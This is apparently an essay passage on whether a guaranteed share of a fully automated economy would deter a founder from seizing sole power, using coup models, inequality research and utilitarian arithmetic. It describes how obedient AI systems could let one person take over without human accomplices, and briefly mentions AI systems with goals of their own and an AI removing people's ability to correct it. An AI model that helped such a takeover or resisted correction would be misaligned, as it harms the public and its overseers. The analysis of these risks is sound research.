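Przeworski has remained confident that rich democracies will not suddenly collapse. Democracy Paradox (2020) quotes him as finding such a collapse unimaginable in a country with the income of the United States. He is less sure that rich democracies will avoid backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens the courts, the press and the other institutions that could remove it. *How Democracies End*, The Common Reader's review of his later work, says he considers backsliding a real possibility even in rich countries, and that leaders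 who have weakened institutions this way have proved hard to remove.

Wealth offers much less protection against democratic erosion than against coups. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) identified 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average. They counted a country only if there was a substantial decline both in the limits that voters and civil society place on the government and in those that courts and legislatures place on it. After they accounted for inequality, income per person had no apparent effect. In a model that also allowed erosion to become more common over time, poorer countries were somewhat more likely to experience it, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

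Inequality predicted democratic erosion in more than 100 versions of Rau and Stokes's analysis. The estimated risk in a given year was 4 percent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 percent for one as unequal as the United States, and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent was the best predictor by a small margin. These correlations don't prove that inequality causes erosion, but Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that erosion causes inequality.

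A founder's guaranteed share is itself an extreme case of inequality. If one person receives a thousandth of the world's income, and most of the rest goes to other owners of AI and robots, average income may rise enormously while inequality, the best-supported risk factor for democratic erosion, gets worse. *Why Democracies Survive* is more optimistic. It examines democracies that survived or broke down between 1920 and 2019 and concludes that affluent ones remain very likely to endure, with a few exceptions such as Turkey. But it studies survival rather than erosion, and many eroding democracies survive.

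The cost of failure can explain the difference between coups and erosion. Suppose a president values serving out a normal term at 0.9 and permanent power at 1. If a failed coup means prison, worth 0, a coup is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If the president tries to pack the courts instead, the worst likely outcome is losing the next election and retiring, worth 0.8, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 percent. The president is equally satisfied with a normal term in both cases, but erosion puts much less at risk.

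A company leader might have similar options. They could win one more government contract, or give themselves the final say over how a model behaves, and withdraw if anyone objected. They would never have to risk the whole share on one attempt. The argument for keeping the share is strongest when a power grab is a single gamble. Recent history suggests that this is no longer the usual way to take over a rich country.

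### When the wealth doesn't depend on the people

Przeworski and Limongi left six countries out of their analysis because at least half of those countries' income came from oil. But Iraq in 1979 and Gabon and Iran in 1976, which were also oil producers, were among the richest dictatorships they included. *Why Democracies Survive* is likewise optimistic only about countries whose wealth comes from industry, not from rents, which are payments for the use of something scarce, like an oil field or a mine.

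The reason may be that oil is easier to capture than a factory economy. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, one from industry and the other from oil. After a coup in the industrial country, engineers emigrate, workers strike, and output falls by 80 percent. Oil production needs only a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, so after a coup in the oil country output falls by 10 percent. The new ruler controls $20 billion a year in the first country and $90 billion in the second.

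An economy run by AI would be more like the oil country, since chips and robots don't emigrate or go on strike. Growth from full automation would therefore make power more rewarding to seize, without the protection against seizures that has usually come with industrial wealth.

In debates about AI and the concentration of power, Norway is the favourite example of people who think that coups lose their appeal once everyone is fairly rich. They point out that it was already a prosperous democracy when it began to earn a lot from oil, and that it didn't become noticeably more authoritarian. They expect it would remain democratic even if oil grew to 95 percent of its economy, and would share enough of the money to make its poorest tenth better off than the richest tenth of any large Western country today.

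Sceptics reply that Nigeria and Congo are more typical of what happens to countries with valuable resources. The defenders answer, fairly, that neither was a rich democracy when the money arrived. But Norway is the only country in the comparison that was, and oil has never come anywhere near 95 percent of its economy. Norway also needed ordinary Norwegians to staff its army, its tax offices and nearly all its industries other than oil. Its experience is good evidence that a rich democracy can absorb a windfall, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government and the owners no longer needed anybody else.

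Venezuela, another oil exporter, is the only country in Rau and Stokes's sample that began the period as a democracy and ended it as an autocracy.

### Fear of the other side

The sceptics also reply that factions may fight because they fear what the winners will do to them, even if nobody wants more resources. AI would make it easier to crush a rival group, because the attackers would no longer have to worry about revolts or workers sabotaging their supplies. Disputes over identity might also become more bitter once people no longer had to worry about money. Each faction could then see defeat as a threat to its existence, and seize power to prevent the others from doing so.

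Fear of losing their wealth has led people who were already rich to support a dictatorship. Przeworski retells Karl Marx's account of France between 1848 and 1851, when workers had just gained the vote and property owners feared that they would use it to take the property away. The owners gave up their own political power to a military dictatorship that they hoped would protect their wealth.

If losing an election means losing everything, accepting the result no longer guarantees any share, and there may be no next election to win. A person with satiable wants then has as much reason to fight as anyone else, because they must survive to enjoy anything. The argument that satisfied people have less reason to seize power works only among people who don't expect each other to cheat or kill.

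Przeworski thinks workers and owners in rich democracies came to trust each other this much partly because they needed each other. Workers depended on owners to invest, so they limited their demands for higher wages and taxes, which allowed owners to accept democracy. Full automation would end this mutual dependence because owners would no longer need workers. Workers could then gain nothing by offering to cooperate or threatening to stop.

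Seizing power defensively may also fail to bring safety. By the mid-1970s, parts of Brazil's business class were alarmed by the ambitions of the military, which had ruled since 1964, and had become much more favourable to democracy. The generals still needed people to invest, but a founder who took power with the help of an army, or of AI systems that turned out to have goals of their own, might have nothing to offer these allies afterwards.

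### Plots that no longer need other people

Coups may be rare in rich countries because nobody wants to attempt them or because everybody expects them to fail. The two explanations are hard to separate statistically, since either one would keep potential plotters from trying.

There are good reasons to expect a seizure of power in a rich country to fail. Przeworski and Limongi describe, without endorsing it as a general law, a common account of why dictatorships fall as countries develop. In this account, production comes to depend on the active cooperation of employees, who have skills and knowledge their superiors lack, so orders from above are no longer enough to run the country. A military government that seized a modern economy would have to persuade millions of employees to keep working. If this is what has protected rich democracies, an AI workforce would remove the protection, however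 satisfied the founders were.

The need for other people also affects whose preferences count. Suppose a coup requires 20 officers and one officer in ten would be willing to join. The leader would have to approach about 200, and 180 of them would hear of the plan and refuse. In a country where most officers are comfortable, even a fanatical leader with a limitless use for resources would probably be betrayed. The historical record is therefore mostly evidence of what ordinary members of a conspiracy want. With enough obedient AI systems, a founder wouldn't have to recruit anyone, and only the founder's own preferences would matter. Even if 99 people in 100 would rather keep their share, the hundredth would still be a danger if able to act alone.

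The outcome may depend on what kind of AI is developed. If machines were most productive under human managers, a company would become stronger by employing more people and sharing the proceeds with them. It could try to force them to work, but forced workers put in less effort and need constant supervision, and orders from the top make poor use of what they know. If machines worked best without humans, the company would gain nothing by including anyone.

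Like Drexler's two parties, the rich in Przeworski's model have much less to gain than a founder, since a successful coup in the worked example raises their income by only 29 percent. An army officer on an ordinary salary who takes over a country is a closer historical match for the founder. In a rich country, such an officer would gain an enormous amount compared with their pay, yet officers there almost never try. That is mildly encouraging, but it again leaves open whether they are contented or merely outnumbered. The model also counts only income, so it doesn't cover officers who want power for its own sake.

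## Wanting rank, power over others, or one rule for everyone

Some of what people want from ruling a country has little to do with income. A general may want to outrank every other general, give orders that nobody can refuse, or make the whole population follow his religion. These wants concern what other people have or do, so an economy 1,000 times larger doesn't by itself meet any of them. A founder who has them may be far from satisfied with $100 trillion a year, but gains much smaller than sole control are sometimes enough.

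### Being first

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only when meeting those needs would lift them above their neighbours. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and thought that people might by then have met their absolute needs and turned to other things. He thought relative needs might have no limit, because they rise with the general standard of living.

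In the 1970s another economist, Fred Hirsch, described what he called positional goods, which growth can't make more plentiful, such as the house with the best view in town or the top job in a profession. If everyone's income doubles, the price of that house doubles too, and the same person ends up living in it. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A founder with 0.1 percent of the economy could outbid nearly anyone for the house, but if two equally rich founders want it, growth won't let them both have it.

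Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half of their possible income to be ahead. According to *Mea Culpa*, the economist Robin Hanson's digest of such studies, attractiveness and intelligence were among the goods for which rank mattered most in this survey, and vacation time was the one for which it mattered least. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, found mostly similar results in France.

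We can estimate how much weight on relative income the first choice implies. Let utility be *(1 − g)·ln(own income) + g·ln(own income/others' income)*, where *g* is that weight. Choosing the first world lowers a person's utility by *(1 − g)·ln 2* because their income is half as large, and raises it by *g·ln 4* because they earn twice as much as others instead of half as much. The gain is larger than the loss whenever *g* is above one-third.

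Under this formula, the desire for a lead has no limit, because each doubling of the lead adds the same value. But the answers fit equally well with people wanting to be ahead and not caring by how much. Solnick's later research gives some support to this second explanation. The University of Vermont, where she taught, suggested "just ahead of the Joneses" as a catchphrase for how Americans want to compare with their neighbours.

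First place fully satisfies someone who only wants to be ahead. If the founder has 0.1 percent of the economy and the richest rival has 0.2 percent, the founder comes first by gaining slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. Sole control would add 99.9 percentage points, nearly all of which wouldn't improve the founder's rank.

Now suppose the founder values having their personal wants met, which the share does, at 0.8, being first at another 0.2, and a failed power grab at zero. A founder in second place would break even on a power grab with an 80 percent chance of success, while a founder already in first place would have no reason to attempt one. Even the founder in second place probably has a better option. They could stake half of their share on a new business with a 10 percent chance of overtaking the rival. If the business fails, the other half still pays for everything they want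 for themselves, so their expected utility rises from 0.8 to 0.82. Wanting to be first is therefore a good reason to take big business risks, which could still be dangerous for everyone else if the business is building more powerful AI.

If several founders each want to be the richest, only one can succeed. The others will stay disappointed however much the economy grows, unless they can find another ranking to care about, such as who made the most important discovery. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that growth at least allows everyone to have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal.

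Sole control might even spoil the kind of rank that depends on admiration. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001) describes a "Dictator's Dilemma", which is that no dictator can be sure how much support he really has. People who could lose everything by withholding praise will praise the ruler whatever they think. A founder who wants sincere admiration would do better to seek it from people who are free to withhold it.

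### Having more than before

People also compare what they have with what they used to have. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which the arrival of superintelligent AI goes well and human labour becomes obsolete. One of the desires he considers is for improvement itself, which means having more tomorrow than today.

A share can meet this want for a very long time if the founder starts modestly. Someone who spends $1 million this year and 1 percent more each year will take about 1,850 years to reach $100 trillion a year. Sole control would allow about 700 more years of such increases. If the founder spends everything they have from the start, sole control gives them one very large improvement. After that, their income can grow only as fast as the economy, as it would have with the share.

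Keynes describes a more extreme case, borrowed from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A professor owes a tailor £2,000 and persuades him to wait another year for twice as much. The professor has done this every year and expects never to pay. Keynes thought some people would keep blindly pursuing wealth even in an age of plenty, because they always care more about the distant results of what they do than about enjoying anything now. No amount will satisfy the tailor, but he waits because he thinks he loses nothing by it, so we can't infer that he would stake the £2,000 on a coin toss.

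### Power for safety and power for its own sake

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that all people have a restless desire for power that ends only in death. He blamed this only partly on greed. Even a person who could be content with moderate power, he argued, can't be sure of keeping what they have without getting more. A founder who wants power to protect their share would lose most of their reason to seek sole control if that share were reliably guaranteed.

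In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Russell (1950) said he thought the love of power was insatiable and that only omnipotence could completely satisfy it, so a guaranteed share would not remove this motive. He tells a story about the Prussian commander Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and called him a fool for having all this and still running after Moscow. Blücher was in effect arguing for keeping the share, since Napoleon already had every luxury available in his time and risked it all on an invasion that failed.

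Russell believed that love of power was by far the strongest motive in the lives of important men, because it is especially common among energetic people. He offered this as an observation, without measuring it. It seems plausible that people who love power are more likely than others to end up running large companies, but we can't infer from this how many founders would pursue power as far as Napoleon did. Fame can also satisfy some ambitious people, since, as Russell points out, it is easy to have glory without power.

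A share can buy plenty of ordinary authority. At $1 million a year each, $100 trillion would pay 100 million employees, which should be enough for anyone who just enjoys running a large organisation. But Russell observed that power over people shows itself in making them do what they would rather not do. Someone who wants that kind of power would get little of it from employees who are glad to have the job and can resign. They need people who can't refuse, and such people are harder to find when everybody is rich enough to live without taking orders.

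Even the desire for power over others may level off well before sole control. Someone might be content to rule one country or one city. But they would probably still need a coup to get it, so a limited desire for power isn't necessarily safe for the people nearby.

### Counting control separately from consumption

Income is a poor measure of what such a founder wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a payoff that counts control and consumption separately:

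payoff = (1 − c)·v + c·k

Here *v* is the payoff from consumption, *k* is the share of control, and *c* is the weight on control. Mohseni applies the formula to humanity as a whole, with *k* standing for people's ability to correct AI systems. If people care enough about that ability, an AI that took it away couldn't make up for the loss by making them rich.

The formula also works for a founder who wants power over others, if *k* is the fraction of humanity that must obey them. The guaranteed share brings *v* close to 1 but leaves *k* close to 0, while sole control brings both to 1. If failure is worth nothing, the break-even chance of success is *1 − c*. That is 99 percent if the weight *c* that the founder puts on power over others is 0.01, 70 percent if it is 0.3, and 10 percent if it is 0.9.

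Growth does little to change this. A founder whose fortune gives them a *v* of 0.9 today, with *c* at 0.3, has a break-even chance of 63 percent. After 1,000-fold growth it is 70 percent, and further growth cannot raise it.

Mohseni's condition for when consumption can't make up for losing all control also determines when no payment could persuade a ruler to step down. A ruler with complete control and a consumption payoff of *v₀* will refuse to give up control for any amount of consumption if *(1 − c)(1 − v₀)* is less than *c*. A despot in a poor country with a *v₀* of 0.5 refuses if *c* is above one-third. A ruler with every luxury will refuse with even a slight love of power (a small *c*), because *v₀* is close to 1.

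### Wintrobe's two dictators

Ronald Wintrobe, the economist who described the dictator's dilemma, built a theory of dictatorship on the choice between power and consumption. According to The Independent Review (1999), his dictators maximise a weighted average of the two. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) examines the two extremes. The "tinpot" wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as possible on staying in office. The "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get.

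In the model, as Islam and Winer (2001) explain in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, a dictator produces power from repression and loyalty. Repression means restricting speech, the press and the opposition. Loyalty is more like capital. The dictator can build it up by handing out favours, and it also grows when the economy does well. Mild repression can increase loyalty, because it makes links with the opposition riskier, but beyond some point harsher repression reduces it. The totalitarian keeps increasing repression until any more would reduce loyalty so much that his power would fall. The tinpot stops as soon as he has enough power to survive.

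A simple example shows why the tinpot and the totalitarian respond to growth in opposite ways. It covers only the range in which repression reduces loyalty. Suppose power equals repression multiplied by loyalty, and loyalty equals a starting level, which depends on the economy, minus repression. The tinpot uses the least repression that gives him the 12 units of power he needs. The totalitarian uses whatever level of repression gives him the most power.

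| Economy | Starting loyalty | Tinpot's repression | Totalitarian's repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Normal | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Boom | 13 | 1 | 6.5 |

In a boom, the tinpot has more loyalty than he needs, so he represses people less and spends the savings on himself. The totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to repress people further. In a recession, the tinpot must repress more to survive, while the totalitarian has to repress less. Losing one unit of starting loyalty changes the tinpot's repression as much as gaining five. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's book, the theory treats the Shah of Iran as a tinpot who made the classic mistake of relaxing repression when the economy got worse.

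Islam and Winer tested these predictions on 128 regimes between 1967 and 1992, using ratings of political rights and civil liberties. As predicted, growth reduced freedom in totalitarian regimes and economic decline reduced it under tinpots. But in some of their estimates growth also seemed to reduce freedom under tinpots, which contradicts the theory. They acknowledge that their method of telling the two apart was crude. They couldn't observe what rulers wanted, so they classified the least free countries in 1988 as totalitarian and other dictatorships as tinpots. A ruler who cared only about personal luxury but ran a brutal police state would be wrongly classified as totalitarian.

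A founder with a tinpot's tastes has no use for a coup, since a guaranteed share already pays for the luxuries they want. Wintrobe finds that military dictatorships, which he counts as tinpots, tend to be short-lived and often hand power to civilians voluntarily, as we would expect of people who want office mainly for its comforts. A share would not satisfy a founder with a totalitarian's tastes in the same way, because a richer economy gives them more to turn into power. Wintrobe thinks the most important limit on a totalitarian is that people withdraw their loyalty as repression increases. AI could remove that limit, because obedient AI systems would keep obeying.

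### Rules for the whole world

An ideology may require everyone to live by one rule, or forbid something everywhere. A founder who believes in it might want very little for themselves but care how many people comply, so owning 99 percent of the economy wouldn't satisfy them if the owners of the other 1 percent kept breaking the rule. (Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible needs resources rather than compliance.) Abundance may not make such ideologies fade. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that competition for resources underlies the religious, ethnic and other grievances that lead to war, but that its effects would persist even if the competition disappeared.

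A founder with a guaranteed share who wanted to convert the world could spend $12,500 a year on preaching to each of 8 billion people. Sole control would also let the founder force people to attend services and punish anyone who left. It would do much less to make them believe, unless the founder controlled everything children learned. Someone who wants sincere belief therefore has less to gain from a power grab than someone who would settle for outward obedience.

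A treaty doesn't help much when the followers of two faiths each want the whole world to share theirs, because they can't both get it. The most they can agree on is to compete by persuasion. If a founder thinks their faith has a 30 percent chance of winning everyone over peacefully, and no chance after a failed power grab, then the power grab would need a 30 percent chance of success to break even on that want alone.

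**A ban on creating suffering.** Agreement is much more likely here, because few people want suffering for its own sake. People usually cause it while producing something else, such as cheap meat. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn expected a rich society to satisfy values like this easily. If producers everywhere could avoid causing suffering at a cost of 0.02 percent of the economy, a founder with 0.1 percent could cover the whole cost and keep four-fifths of the share. But paying people to stop also rewards anyone who threatens to start, a problem that a treaty with penalties avoids.

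**A ban on artificial minds** would take little from other people if machines without minds could do all the work. If only machines with minds can do it, everyone would lose the enlarged economy, and the founder couldn't compensate them because the founder's own share would shrink too. Few governments would sign a treaty on those terms, which might tempt the founder to impose the ban by force. But the AI systems used to seize and keep power might themselves be artificial minds, in which case the founder would have to break the ban to enforce it.

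How well a treaty must work depends on whether the founder wants few violations or none. The fully automated economy Carl Shulman describes would use 10¹⁶ watts. If a treaty limited artificial minds to a millionth of that, they would still have 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 500 million minds at the 20 watts a human brain uses. Someone who wants as few artificial minds as possible could reasonably call this a near-complete success, but someone who wants none would call it a failure. Sole control might fail that second person too, since a ruler would also have to find every hidden computer. A ruler's ban would not necessarily outlast a treaty either, because the ruler may die or change their mind, and successors may not share the ideology.

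A treaty can make a power grab less attractive if the attempt would put the treaty at risk. Suppose a founder cares only about preventing suffering, and a treaty would prevent 95 percent of it while sole control would prevent all of it. If a failed power grab would destroy the treaty and leave no ban in its place, the attempt would need a 95 percent chance of success to break even. If the treaty would survive, the founder would lose nothing they care about by failing, so only scruples could stop them from trying.

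Someone also has to enforce the treaty. Mohseni argues that if people have lost all leverage over an AI except the laws that still bind it, their fate depends on whoever enforces those laws. An agency that can search every computer on Earth raises the same worry, because it might come close to having sole control itself. Governments could limit the danger by having one body inspect and another decide on penalties, and by forbidding both to act on anything except the treaty's one rule. How much power the inspectors need depends on what they are looking for. Enforcing a ban on factory farming requires finding buildings full of animals, while enforcing a total ban on artificial minds may require finding a single machine that uses no more electricity than a light bulb.

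## Moral values that always have a use for more resources

A founder who wants as many happy lives as possible could leave other people free to live as they like, unlike someone who wants everyone to obey one rule. But this founder would want every galaxy, because each one could hold more happy people.

This ambition is kinder than building endless monuments to oneself, but the arithmetic is the same. A founder with linear preferences and 0.1 percent of the economy breaks even on a power grab at a 0.1 percent chance of success. That figure assumes the founder places no value on what other people would do with the remaining 99.9 percent, which would be strange for somebody who cares about everyone's happiness. Counting that value changes the break-even chance less than one might hope.

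### Why more happy lives always need more stars

A second sandwich is worth less to someone who has just eaten one, but it's worth as much as the first to another hungry person. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, so on this view value rises in proportion to resources as long as there are more to use. If one star can support ten billion happy people, two such stars can support twenty billion, and the second ten billion matter as much as the first.

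*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives could be supported in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of roughly 10¹³ stars that includes our galaxy. Bostrom assumes that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate without digital minds. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

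According to Bostrom, the conclusion holds for anyone, utilitarian or not, who doesn't value future lives less for being far off and whose values are aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy. It can hold even if only a significant part of someone's values is like this.

Later estimates cover a much larger region. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the limit at about 16.6 billion light years for something that leaves today at the speed of light. The 20 billion reachable galaxies in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) would have about a billion times as many stars as the supercluster. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would get half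 as far, and so reach only one-eighth of the volume. Anyone who wanted to gather the matter in one place would lose most of it, since moving it against the expansion uses up mass. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) calculates that 35 percent would remain, or 7.7 percent if the settlers had travelled out at the speed of light.

These huge numbers matter to a founder who also cares about staying alive. Someone who would sacrifice their life to create 1,000 happy people will give little weight to their own risk of dying when 10³⁸ lives are at stake. The numbers don't change the break-even chance of a purely linear founder, because that chance depends only on fractions of the total.

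### Moral views that need much less

Most people's moral views are probably easier to satisfy. In the common-sense utopia that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, 100 billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Someone content with this has no moral reason to want more than one solar system. But a total utilitarian would think that even an ideal society filling the Milky Way achieved only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

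People who think morality concerns only those who already exist or will exist anyway may also be easy to satisfy. Bostrom explained in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would be terrible because it would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, but nobody would lose anything by never coming into existence. However, he thought even this view might require vast resources. If people alive today could live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, and each extra year was as good as the last, value on this view would increase almost linearly with resources.

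Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes an alternative to adding up everyone's wellbeing. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains it using a map of all possible kinds of experience. The first lives of a given kind brighten their region of the map a lot, and further copies add less and less until the region reaches its maximum brightness. A founder who accepted this view would have little use for 20 billion galaxies if a small share could light up most of the map. Whether it could depends on how many kinds of valuable experience there are and how quickly each region reaches its maximum.

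The view also has a strange consequence. A reader's comment on the Forethought newsletter imagines a map on which the regions for certain kinds of bliss and torment are already full. Moving any number of people from that bliss to that torment would then leave the total value unchanged, so the pleasure one person gets from a sweet could justify it. This follows only if the value of suffering levels off in the same way as the value of happiness.

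### Counting what others would do with the rest

Let *s* be the founder's share of all resources. A unit of resources is worth 1 if the founder decides how to use it and *q* if other people do. A total utilitarian founder might set *q* at 0.8 if they expected others to create nearly as many happy lives, or at 0.1 if they expected others to leave most galaxies empty. Let *d* be the damage a failed power grab does, on the scale where the founder using all resources is worth 1.

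If nobody seizes power, the future is worth *s + q(1 − s)*. If the founder succeeds, it's worth 1. If the founder fails, others hold everything, so it's worth *q − d*. Dividing the loss from failure by the difference between success and failure, as before, gives:

p* = [s(1 − q) + d] / [(1 − q) + d]

When a failed attempt does no damage, this reduces to *p\* = s*. The founder with 0.1 percent breaks even at a 0.1 percent chance of success, whatever they think of other people's plans. Even a founder who sets *q* at 0.99, and so thinks others would use the resources almost as well, should take the gamble. Success would improve the future by 0.00999. Failure would make it worse by 0.00001, about a thousand times less, because the lost share would go to people who would also use it well.

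Damage can change the answer. The break-even chance is 60 percent when *q* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.3, but about 5 percent when *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05. The table shows how the break-even chance depends on the fraction of other people's future that a failed attempt would destroy.

| Fraction of others' value destroyed by failure | q = 0.8 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
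| One-tenth | 29% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Half | 67% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| All | 80% | 10% | 1.1% |

If a founder's values are linear in resources, respect for other people's values therefore discourages them from trying to take sole control mainly because of what a failed attempt would destroy. A founder who thinks others would waste the universe has little to lose, even if failure ends civilisation.

Total utilitarians may also count only lasting damage. Bostrom argues that they should care far more about whether humanity settles the galaxies than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a failed power grab that started a world war and set civilisation back 1,000 years would be about as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The war would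 hardly affect this calculation unless it did permanent harm, though most people would think it reason enough not to attempt the power grab.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives reasons to expect permanent harm. A catastrophe that killed billions could destroy existing democracies, and MacAskill thinks the present level of democracy is higher than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative and trusting. If so, a total utilitarian should take the war much more seriously.

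Someone who tried to gain control quietly, and withdrew when the plan looked likely to fail, might do no lasting damage. So for a founder with these values, the formula is a stronger argument against violence than against seizing power. Violence can also reduce the value of winning. If winning left the future worth 0.9 instead of 1, the break-even chance in the 60 percent example would rise to 75 percent.

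### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

How a founder sets *q* depends partly on how easily people could reach a very good future without aiming for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that few futures would qualify. On a linear view, people would have to use most of the reachable resources in very nearly the best way.

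People could easily disagree about the best way to turn resources into wellbeing. If wellbeing is just pleasant experience, the ideal might be a galaxy full of minds that feel bliss and do nothing else. If wellbeing also requires knowledge, friendship and achievement, that galaxy might be almost worthless. The two views rarely conflict today, because health and money increase wellbeing on either view, but they would conflict once people could design new minds. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which minds and experiences to create, out of a vast number of possibilities.

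Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than most others, just as a few cities and fortunes are far larger than most. They mention a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence for a claim about how to use galaxies.

They also offer a simple model, in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but the product averages only about 0.03, because one low score is enough to make the product low. This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If a society's wisdom determined how well it did on every factor, so that all five scores were always equal, the product would average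 0.17.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5 to 10 percent as good as it could be. A founder who set *q* at 0.075 and felt sure of using everything perfectly would break even at a 7.6 percent chance of success, even if failure was certain to cause human extinction.

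The founder has no good reason to feel so sure. If nearly everyone is likely to miss the target, the founder probably will too. Suppose the founder and everybody else would each achieve a tenth of what is possible. Sole control would then improve nothing, and if a failed attempt to gain it did any damage, the founder should refuse to try unless success were certain.

The founder might reply that the target is whatever they themselves would value after long reflection, which they can discover better than anyone else. This reply is weaker if there are moral facts that hold regardless of what people think, because being the founder doesn't give anyone special knowledge of them. If there are no such facts, the founder may be right that other people would use the galaxies for things the founder would never value.

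### Whether the narrow target is a reason to seek power

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses whether everyone who cares about achieving the best futures should gain as much power as they can, if those futures are a narrow target and other people won't aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer by comparing a world where people's moral views never converge, however long they reflect, with one where a reasonably large fraction of humans, AI systems and aliens would come to agree.

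In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a person in the world without agreement has a billionth of all power and might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime. This raises the value of the future to a millionth of what the person could achieve with all the power. They suppose that in the world with agreement, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that the future will be 10 percent as good as possible if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would do as much good. They think someone who devoted their life to improving humanity's chance of survival could do better, so people should mostly act as if agreement is possible.

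This is a good answer for nearly everyone, but Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for people who could enormously multiply their power, such as the founder. If moral views never converge, even a 1 percent chance of sole control is worth about 0.01 to the founder, which is 10,000 times the gain in the example.

A founder who considers the two worlds equally likely should take both into account. Suppose *q* and *d* are both zero without agreement, and 0.8 and 0.3 respectively with it. The averages are then 0.4 and 0.15, which gives a break-even chance of 20 percent. MacAskill adds a more debatable reason for focusing on the world with agreement. He expects he would care much more about the distant universe in that world. A founder who cared only a tenth as much about the world without agreement would break even at 50 percent.

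### Uncertainty, duty and very small chances

A founder who isn't certain of total utilitarianism should also consider views that a common-sense utopia would nearly satisfy. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a case with three equally likely views, one of them linear. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, or about 0.53 on average. A founder who accepted this average would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the chance of the best future was above 53 percent.

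But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people should have responded by giving the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices between outcomes of a known size, which seems absurd.

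They compare several methods of handling moral uncertainty, using a choice that resembles a power grab. The safer option offers a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, 5 percent of a near-best future and 5 percent of extinction. The more ambitious option offers a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of a dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the safer option. A method that gives each view's outcomes the same statistical spread favours it only slightly, while comparing the views in pairs favours the more ambitious option. Moral uncertainty therefore doesn't reliably restrain a founder, because its effect depends on the method they use to handle it.

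A duty not to seize power could be more reliable. MacAskill says he doesn't think people should always maximise the good, whatever the means. A founder might likewise believe that nobody has a right to rule everyone else, however well they would do it. To stop a linear founder, this belief has to work as a prohibition, not as one more consideration to weigh against 20 billion galaxies.

Founders with different moral views also have a practical reason to want such a prohibition. MacAskill sees no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. If ten linear founders with equal shares and equal chances of winning fought for sole control, each could expect to end up with at most their existing share minus whatever the fighting destroyed, so all of them would do better under a rule against trying to seize control.

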